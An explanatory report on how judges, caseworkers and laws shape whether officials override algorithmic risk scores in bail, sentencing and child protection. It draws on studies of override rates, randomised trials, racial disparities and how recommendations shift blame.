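# Human-in-the-loop design for high-stakes AI: how organisations and laws shape whether people can overrule machines

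## From a score to a decision about a person

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, a person must act before a system's output takes effect. Courts, immigration authorities and benefits agencies use it. Software scores people or recommends a decision about them, and an official keeps the legal power to decide otherwise.

Bail is the decision researchers have examined most closely. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused, who has not yet been convicted, waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. Bail is mainly meant to bring the accused back to court and protect the public in the meantime. Many American courts require money for release. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in Kentucky in 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

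At sentencing, a judge chooses a convicted person's punishment, sometimes with the help of a background report on that person. Pennsylvania has a risk tool that recommends when judges should order such a report, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies how judges there resisted it. Benefits decisions determine who qualifies for public help, how much they get and, where help is scarce, who gets it first. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright gives the example of housing for homeless people in the United States, where an assessment of need helps to rank applicants and available homes are offered in that order. Albright contrasts this with bail, where judges have no preset limit on how many people they may release.

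### What a points-based risk tool does

The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free bail tool. Four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) have adopted it statewide, and many counties use it, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the programme that supports the tool's users. The developers collected 1.5 million case records but could use only about half, because in the rest the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete, according to the programme's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*. Someone who stays in jail cannot miss a court date, so their case cannot show what would have happened if they had been released.

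The developers picked nine factors from the usable records: age, whether the current offence is violent, any charge already pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before that, and any past sentence to incarceration. Each factor carries a whole number of points, which differs across three outcomes: failing to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence.

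In this invented example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for theft. He has one charge pending and one old misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
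| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The sums are easy to do on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids that and requires automated scoring, to avoid human error. The resulting scores are numbers or levels that software assigns to a case, and they describe how groups of people behaved. In Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, a 4 for failure to appear means a 73% likelihood of coming to court, and a 5 for new arrest means a 55% likelihood of staying arrest-free. The judge cannot tell from the scores whether this particular man will come to court or stay arrest-free. A county that has just adopted the tool does not know its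 own percentages until it has collected local results.

The PSA software adds up weights that researchers worked out in advance, so it isn't machine learning in the sense the phrase now suggests. An earlier Kentucky tool was simpler. It had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points, including seven for a pending case. Some systems are more complex, and Albright describes COMPAS, which has hundreds of inputs, as a black-box machine-learning model. But many of the systems officials use are checklists or fixed rules. A defence lawyer with the points table can recalculate a PSA score in a minute or two, which makes it harder to blame an official's deference on opaque technology.

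### One arrest, from booking to appeal

Suppose the arrest happens in New Jersey, which has published its process in unusual detail. The police decide first. For a low-level offence, an officer can issue a summons and release the man at once, according to New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Division Overview* (2018). If the officer wants a warrant instead, a municipal judge or court administrator must approve it, and has a preliminary risk assessment based on the man's criminal record to consult. If the warrant is approved, he goes to the county jail, and staff run the full PSA only after that.

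Police also choose the booking charge, which can affect the risk tool's recommendation. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured this effect with 1,916 records from a San Francisco pilot. They removed the booking charges that never led to a conviction and recalculated each recommendation. Those charges had raised the recommended level of supervision in about 27% of cases. Prosecutors reviewed police charges, but typically about 48 hours after booking, and the risk report was due within 24. The 27% figure is rough, because an acquittal does not prove that the charge was baseless. It could also be too low, because plea bargaining starts from the charges on file, so an inflated charge can end in a guilty plea and be counted as sound.

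A member of New Jersey's pretrial services staff opens the case and starts the assessment, and the software searches the courts' databases for the nine factors. Staff audit the result, and prosecutors and defence lawyers can report errors, but none of them can change the weights.

The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a separate document, sets out twelve steps for turning the scores and other facts into a recommendation. Several steps use only the charge. Others direct anyone with a 6 on either scale towards a recommendation against release. For everyone else, a grid matches the two scores to a level of monitoring. The 21-year-old's 4 and 5 lead to level 3, which means weekly contact with a pretrial officer, alternating between phone and in person. This is a recommendation, meaning an action the system proposes by applying a chosen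 rule to a score or to facts.

Without the pending charge, his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 3 and the recommendation would drop to level 1, which means one phone call a month. Some charges can override the scores. Hassan Travis, a Newark man with no convictions, pending charges or missed court dates, scored 1 out of 6 on both scales in 2017, but the recommendation was against release solely because he was charged with first-degree robbery. Lawmakers can change these rules. When New Jersey changed its bail statute for certain firearms offences in 2022, the state's Supreme Court revised the framework to match, as the courts' administrative director announced (Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*).

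Pretrial staff add specific conditions and send the judge a draft order. The man must see a judge within 48 hours of reaching the jail. Before that hearing, the prosecutor decides whether to seek detention, which a New Jersey judge cannot order unless the prosecutor asks for it. In 2017, the reform's first year, courts issued warrants against 44,319 defendants and prosecutors sought detention in 19,366 cases. Of those motions, 5,350 were withdrawn or dismissed. Judges heard the remaining 14,016 and granted 57.4%. Far more people avoided detention because prosecutors did not pursue it than because a judge refused it.

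At the hearing, the judge must consider the scores and the recommendation along with everything else the two sides present. The judge may then override the recommendation, but New Jersey judges must give a reason for doing so. Chief Justice Rabner (2018) describes one override in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*, which also decided Travis's appeal. Mercedes had scored 5 and 6 after a drugs arrest, and the recommendation was against release. The trial judge found that a "pending charge" entry had raised the scores, although police had not yet arrested Mercedes on the earlier charge when the second alleged offence took place. The judge ordered release with monitoring. The Supreme Court agreed that the entry was a mistake but sent the case back, partly because the judge seemed to have given little weight to nine missed court dates.

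Judges in this chain are supervised mostly through rules, and an appeal can change the rules as well as the result. Travis's trial judge ordered detention and listed the recommendation among six reasons, and an intermediate court upheld the order. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Travis had pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge and the appeal was moot, but the justices still used it to rewrite a court rule. A recommendation based only on the charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. People already detained on that basis alone could ask for a new hearing.

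### Predictions, recommendations and four arrangements

Rabner's opinion describes the PSA as "recommending" that Travis stay in jail. The PSA had produced two scores of 1, about the most favourable it can give, and the state's framework had produced the recommendation. The two are easy to confuse because New Jersey prints the recommendation at the top of the PSA report, but they are different kinds of thing. A prediction states what is likely to happen, and later events can show whether it was well calibrated. A recommendation adds a value judgement about what to do at a given likelihood. Albright calls it a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions, and many mappings fit the same predictions.

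The same scores can lead to very different results in different places. For a defendant with the worst score on both scales, Calaveras County's grid estimates a 65% likelihood of coming to court and a 47% likelihood of staying arrest-free, and it assigns the highest of its three levels of release. New Jersey's framework ordinarily recommends against release for the same pair of scores. The two places also divide the legal work differently between the grid and the judge. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises counties to keep detention out of the grid because a judge should decide it under state law after a hearing. The guide also avoids the word "recommendation" and speaks of "presumptive" conditions, which are a starting point for the judge. A judge with a full docket may not treat a presumption any differently from a recommendation.

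With that distinction in hand, Albright sorts decision systems along a spectrum of four arrangements, from least to most reliant on software:

- The official gets no algorithmic information.
- The official gets a score and decides what to make of it.
- The official gets a score and a recommendation.
- A rule fixes the outcome, and no official decides the individual case.

Most of the practical problems arise between the two ends of the spectrum, though people tend to argue about the ends, comparing unaided judges with machines that might replace them. New Jersey uses a score and a recommendation. Kentucky moved from scores alone to scores with recommendations in June 2011, which let Albright study the recommendation's effect separately. A system can also move along the spectrum without any change to its software. If officials approve every recommendation, the third arrangement has in practice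 become the fourth, whatever the statute provides. Data protection law in some places tries to distinguish the two by whether a human was meaningfully involved.

### Following too readily, and not readily enough

Psychologists have named two ways the middle arrangements go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In the formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes from Mosier and colleagues, the first mistake is a commission error and the second is an omission error. A judge who had accepted Mercedes's inflated scores would have made a commission error. The New Jersey Judiciary has published an appeal ruling that describes a possible omission error, in which a trial judge gave weight to a defendant's low scores even though they did not reflect several years the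 defendant had spent in a juvenile facility.

An AI's suggestion can strongly affect a person's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not carry over to hospitals, let alone to courtrooms, but the drop among very experienced readers is a reason not to assume that expertise alone is a safeguard.

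Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people who see an algorithm make mistakes often choose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better. They lose more confidence in the algorithm than in the human after the same mistake. Later research suggests that the setting matters. MIT Sloan reports a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. The law calls for personal treatment in bail and sentencing.

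Both terms attribute the problem to the official's attitude to software, which is only part of the explanation. Some of the worries about Pennsylvania's sentencing tool had little to do with trust in statistics. Several judges feared unexpected consequences later on, and a background report can take 60 days or longer, during which a low-risk defendant might sit in jail. Two probation officers worried about unnecessary work for their departments. A judge can also follow a recommendation they think is mistaken, for reasons outside the case. The legal power to override is therefore different from discretion, which is an official's practical ability to reach a different decision on the merits. New Jersey's statute gives every bail judge the legal power, but how much discretion a judge has depends on the circumstances in which they work.

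## How often judges and caseworkers override scores, and whether it helps

Bail judges override their software fairly often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. These two kinds of override were roughly equal in number because the tool recommended release far more often. Some of the detentions may not have been deliberate overrides, because the researchers counted anyone who could not pay bail as detained.

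When New York City judges override the city's release assessment tool, they are mostly stricter than it recommends. According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), the tool recommended release on recognizance (release on a promise to return) for 79% of people charged with violent felonies from 2021 to 2023, and judges granted it to 25%. The gap was much smaller for misdemeanours, where the tool recommended it for 92% and judges granted it to 78%.

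A high override rate does not show whether the overrides are good. An official who reversed 18 of every 100 recommendations at random would have the same override rate as the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but would catch about 18% of the wrong recommendations and undo about 18% of the right ones. The error-catching rate, the share of wrong recommendations that officials override, is more informative but much harder to measure.

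### Comparing judges when some outcomes are missing

The PSA's developers could not learn how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, and researchers who study overrides have the same difficulty. They call it the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 people and an algorithm would also release 80, but the judge releases ten people the algorithm would jail and jails ten it would release. The records show how the first ten behaved after release, but not how the second ten would have behaved. One shortcut is to assume that the second ten would have behaved like released people with the same scores. But the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the scores missed, and the researchers are trying to find out how often that happens.

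Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota. Judges rotated through shifts, so chance largely determined who heard the case of a person arrested at a given time and place, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their records roughly show how that whole group would behave if released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against what they call the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They fitted a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% if everyone the tool recommended releasing were released. They repeated this at other score cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at any release rate.

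The measure for each judge is then a subtraction:

ΔM = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate)

A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets a zero. A positive number means the judge is worse than the algorithm at picking out who will miss court or get arrested.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Among the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. This suggests that the people the judges jailed were no riskier than the people they released. Releasing everyone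 would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to 14.7 in every 100 defendants, because judges released only 83% of them.

The 90% figure depends on a statistical adjustment for noise, which the researchers made because many judges had few cases. Without that adjustment, the share of judges who did worse was substantially lower. The estimates are also too imprecise to grade individual judges. The result depends little on how far the line is extended. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse. If judges had not been randomly assigned, the same data would have been compatible with any share from 0% to 98%.

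### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges did not override it less often than their colleagues, and experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who they were. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so luck does not explain the differences.

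The better and weaker judges used the information in the scores in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm left out. Before each hearing, judges received a report with the scores and other details, such as the defendant's address and notes from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though such factors did predict misconduct.

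The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better judges for defendants with the same score. The better judges used drug and alcohol conditions and supervision more often. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. The better judges showed no detectable change.

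Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and the setting limits how far it generalises. These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and the public defender added little. A judge in New Jersey, where both sides argue over detention, has more chance to learn something relevant that the software does not have.

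### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly selected subset of these hearings, the judge saw the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the research team wrote that they believed this was the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice. The trial covered a single judge (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*).

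The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The judge overrode 48% of the cash bail recommendations they saw (162 of 335) and 11% of the signature bond recommendations (70 of 613). These override rates are close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city.

The researchers then asked whether the recommendations reduced mistakes. A judge can release someone who then misses court or is arrested again, or can impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly. But randomisation made the two groups of defendants alike, so each should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of those people in one group, fewer of them must have faced needless cash bail.

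Seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Any effect was likely to be small, because agreement rose by less than six points and most decisions would have been the same anyway. The researchers also calculated the best and worst results the county could have got by following the tool automatically. For missed court dates and new violent arrests, the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail unnecessarily.

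The algorithm outperformed nine in ten judges in one city but did worse than a judge in Wisconsin. The two comparisons measure different things. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release exactly as many people as the judge, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge working unaided. A tool can rank people well and still recommend too much bail if its designers set the cut-off too strictly. The Wisconsin judge may also have been better than most.

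### Sentencing tools that judges stopped using, or never used

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk people. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and the tool's influence on sentences shrank over time, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the recommendations, which led to shorter sentences, fewer people going to prison and slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

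For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool. Pruss attributes this largely to organisational causes: counties had their own habits about when to order background reports, the sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of opposition, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. An override rate means little in a case like this, because a judge can depart from a recommendation without having looked at it.

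Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges' use of risk assessment at sentencing varied greatly, and the judges they surveyed were divided about whether they wanted it. According to a 2018 report from the American Constitution Society, in two states that adopted risk tools to cut incarceration, the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but hardly changed judges' decisions. Some judges followed the recommendations closely and others barely followed them.

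### How caseworkers talk about a score

Child protection agencies decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and some give their staff a risk score, but no recommendation, to help them decide. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county randomly gave some teams access to a score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to look at the score only after discussing the report.

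The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, staff saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues who were already working with the family.

Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's judgement. Staff tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range, which one called "useless". When a score conflicted with their judgement, they dismissed it, saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or that it could not take the context into account. One team decided against investigating a suspected neglect case with a score of 19, and a caseworker noted that the boy had soap to wash with and had made it home from school.

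Some of these objections were correct. The score did not take the new allegation into account, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a low number. Other objections were guesses about how the model worked. Staff expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. The transcripts do not show who was right, because the researchers did not follow the children afterwards. They also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff knew little about it.

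Two randomised trials tracked outcomes after decisions were made. Grimon and Mills studied 4,681 cases in another Colorado county, where staff could choose whether to consult a similar score. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Injury-related hospital visits fell by 29% among children whose caseworkers had access to the score, and the overall share of families investigated stayed the same.

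Staff did not achieve this by deferring to the score, since they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, they could concentrate on the current allegation and on who had custody. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did at least as well as the tool alone would have, though that comparison is imprecise. They also estimate that requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped.

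Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran the other trial, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Here the gain did come from acting on high scores, so scores may help in more than one way.

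### Whether officials rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools. They point to the frequent overrides, the null result in Wisconsin and the declining influence of Virginia's tool. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with small reductions in incarceration, although more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most.

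That is a fair reading of the evidence on criminal courts, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, and nearly all of the studies are American. They say that judges who saw the PSA in the Wisconsin trial followed it 70% of the time, but that figure matches the rate at which decisions agreed with the PSA when judges did not see it. The review does not cover immigration detention, where officers rarely depart from the software. Effects can also be small on average but strong in borderline cases. Albright found that in such cases in Kentucky, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40%.

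People who often override scores can also show automation bias. A judge might reverse a fifth of recommendations for poor reasons, then accept a mistaken score in the next case without checking it. Researchers can detect this only in cases where they know the software was wrong. A few such cases exist, and Grimon and Mills cite earlier work in which experts partly made up for glitches in an algorithm.

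### The case for following recommendations more often

If most overrides make decisions worse, courts could allow fewer of them. The best-known argument for this is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. Like Angelova and colleagues after them, they relied on courts having assigned cases more or less at random to stricter and more lenient judges. In the simulation, crime before trial (mostly missed court dates) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities also fell.

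Kleinberg and colleagues also found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offences and detained low-risk people accused of serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, it did better than the judges. This is probably because the model kept the judges' general approach but dropped whatever varied from one day to the next. Angelova and colleagues later repeated this exercise and found the same for weaker judges. Better judges outperformed the models trained to imitate them, which suggests that departing from their usual approach improved their decisions.

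The most direct evidence for following recommendations more closely comes from judges who already do so. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, RAND, 2024) compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release defendants. About 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. The extra detention seems not to have improved public safety.

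This is a strong case for automating the decisions, and defendants now jailed for no good reason would benefit most. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automation in the mid-Atlantic city would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year without increasing the number of people detained. Officials who want to keep the power to override should be able to respond to this kind of evidence.

But the case depends on which recommendations judges would be following. The RAND results concern recommendations to release, in a place where many judges were harsher than the tool. In Dane County the tool was harsher than the judge, and following it more closely would have meant more cash bail and more mistakes. The model that Kleinberg and colleagues built has only made decisions in a simulation, whereas courts mostly use simple points systems. (The gap between the two may be small: in the mid-Atlantic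 city a similar machine-learning model reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points.)

A court could also try to restrict overrides to the judges who are good at them. This would preserve the gains from the best 10%, but the court would have to identify those judges. Judges' backgrounds do little to predict how well they override, and a few hundred cases per judge are too few to measure it reliably.

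### What a single predicted outcome leaves out

A common reply is that a just decision involves more than an accurate prediction. If a judge releases a risky defendant for a good reason unrelated to risk, the release will count as a mistake in a study that measures only misconduct. How much this matters depends on what the law allows the judge to consider.

Different goals do not explain why most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. The law there tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges might be concentrating on the kinds of misconduct that matter most. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each incident by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Within groups of defendants,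 by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, the share never fell below 74%.

The case for letting judges override scores is much stronger at sentencing, because a judge may lawfully consider blame and deterrence as well as risk. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were systematically lenient towards young people, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, since young people are thought less responsible for their actions. This leniency is an error if the only goal is to reduce reoffending, but much of it is what judges ought to be doing under sentencing law, and a rule requiring them to follow the score would remove it.

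Even where risk is all that counts, someone has to decide how to compare the two kinds of mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues write this into their formula:

Total loss = (share wrongly released) + w × (share wrongly given cash bail)

The weight w is how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. When w is 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is worse than a missed court date would choose a higher w, and might then prefer a different system. Data cannot determine w. Angelova and colleagues avoid choosing it by holding the release rate constant, but this means accepting the number of people each judge sends to jail as given.

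New arrests can also be a poor measure of reoffending, because they depend on the police as well as the defendant, and many crimes never come to light. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which courts record for everyone. A judge who discounts an arrest-based score for someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood might be correcting an error that none of these studies would detect.

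### Racial gaps

Officials who can override a biased score may correct it or reintroduce their own biases. In New York City, judges' discretion widened racial gaps. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers violent felony cases in which the tool recommended release on recognizance. Judges granted it to 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people. They set bail or ordered detention for 29%, 39% and 44% respectively. The researchers attribute the differences to judges giving too much weight to factors such as criminal history and living situation, which the tool had already counted and which are correlated with race.

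Virginia's judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's recommendations would suggest, and no lawful purpose of sentencing explains the difference. The RAND team found smaller racial gaps in detention among judges who followed recommendations more often. In the Wisconsin trial, showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change accuracy for any racial group.

Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants in the mid-Atlantic city who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges treated the two groups more equally than the algorithm would have. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so they did not have to give up accuracy to treat the groups more equally.

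Child protection offers the clearest example of officials and software correcting each other. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, staff without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children at similar risk. Staff who had the score investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect any resulting increase in harm. The staff's judgement, in turn, prevented the disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children that would have occurred if the county had followed the score automatically.

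## How a recommendation changes who is blamed

A judge who sets bail has to predict what the defendant will do, but also has a reputation to protect. If the judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, newspapers can report it and an opponent can raise it at the next election. If the judge jails someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out, because that person never had the chance. McKay describes the same imbalance in lending, where a bank can see which borrowers failed to repay but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The missing outcomes that make overrides hard to study also protect judges from blame for jailing too many people.

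### What a mistake costs the judge

Albright built a simple model of this imbalance. The judge chooses between harsh bail, which requires money, and lenient bail, which does not. The only costs in the model are to the judge's reputation, and the decision depends on four terms:

- **Misconduct probability:** the chance that the defendant will miss court or get arrested again after lenient bail.
- **Detention probability:** the chance that the defendant will stay in jail after harsh bail. It is below 1 because some people pay and go home.
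- **Detention cost:** the criticism the judge expects for keeping someone in jail.
- **Misconduct cost:** the criticism the judge expects if a defendant commits misconduct after lenient bail.

If a defendant pays harsh bail, goes home and commits a crime, the judge loses nothing, because having been strict now looks right. The judge therefore sets harsh bail when

detention cost ÷ misconduct cost < misconduct probability ÷ detention probability

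This is the same as comparing two expected costs and choosing the smaller. Suppose the misconduct probability is 0.15, the detention probability is 0.5, the detention cost is 1 and the misconduct cost is 4. Harsh bail has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and lenient bail 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, so the judge sets harsh bail.

If the legislature recommends release for defendants like this one and the release goes wrong, the judge can point to the recommendation, and the legislature takes some of the blame. If that lowers the misconduct cost to 3, the cost of lenient bail is 0.45 and the judge switches to it, even though the defendant poses no less risk than before and the judge has learned nothing new about the case.

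A recommendation to detain has the opposite effect. For a safer defendant, with a misconduct probability of 10%, lenient bail has an expected cost of 0.4 when there is no recommendation, and the judge chooses it. But a release that goes wrong looks worse if the judge was advised against it. If this raises the misconduct cost to 6, the expected cost of lenient bail rises to 0.6 and the judge sets harsh bail instead. With these numbers, the judge is lenient up to a misconduct probability of 12.5% with no recommendation, about 17% with a recommendation to release and about 8% with a recommendation to detain.

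Albright gives real examples of both effects. In New York City, observers heard judges say they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that flags people at high risk, said "I'd feel nervous about the liability" of letting such a person go.

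### Kentucky's 2011 reform

Officials usually start receiving predictions and recommendations at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one changed a decision. Kentucky introduced them separately. Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions there from March 2011 to June 2013. A pretrial officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of booking and described the defendant and the arrest, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. The officer could tell the judge whether the state's twelve-question tool rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk, but did not give the numerical score.

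Kentucky's incarcerated population had grown significantly in the decade before a new state law took effect on 8 June 2011. The law recommended lenient bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people rated high risk. Officers calculated the ratings the same way as before. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", so following it saved almost no effort.

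The recommendation depended only on a rating that judges could already get. If recommendations matter only because they inform judges, bail decisions should have stayed the same. If they also reduce the blame judges face for a mistake, lenient bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

Albright tested this in two ways. The first, differences-in-differences, compares the change in bail decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. Relative to the high-risk group, lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%.

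The second, called differences-in-discontinuities, compares only people close to the cut-off. A defendant who scored 13 was rated moderate and one who scored 14 was rated high. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes. The word "high" might worry a judge, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both were also true before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of people just above the cut-off who got lenient bail.

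These estimates are upper limits, because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some may not have done before. To estimate how often judges already used the ratings, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail near the cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

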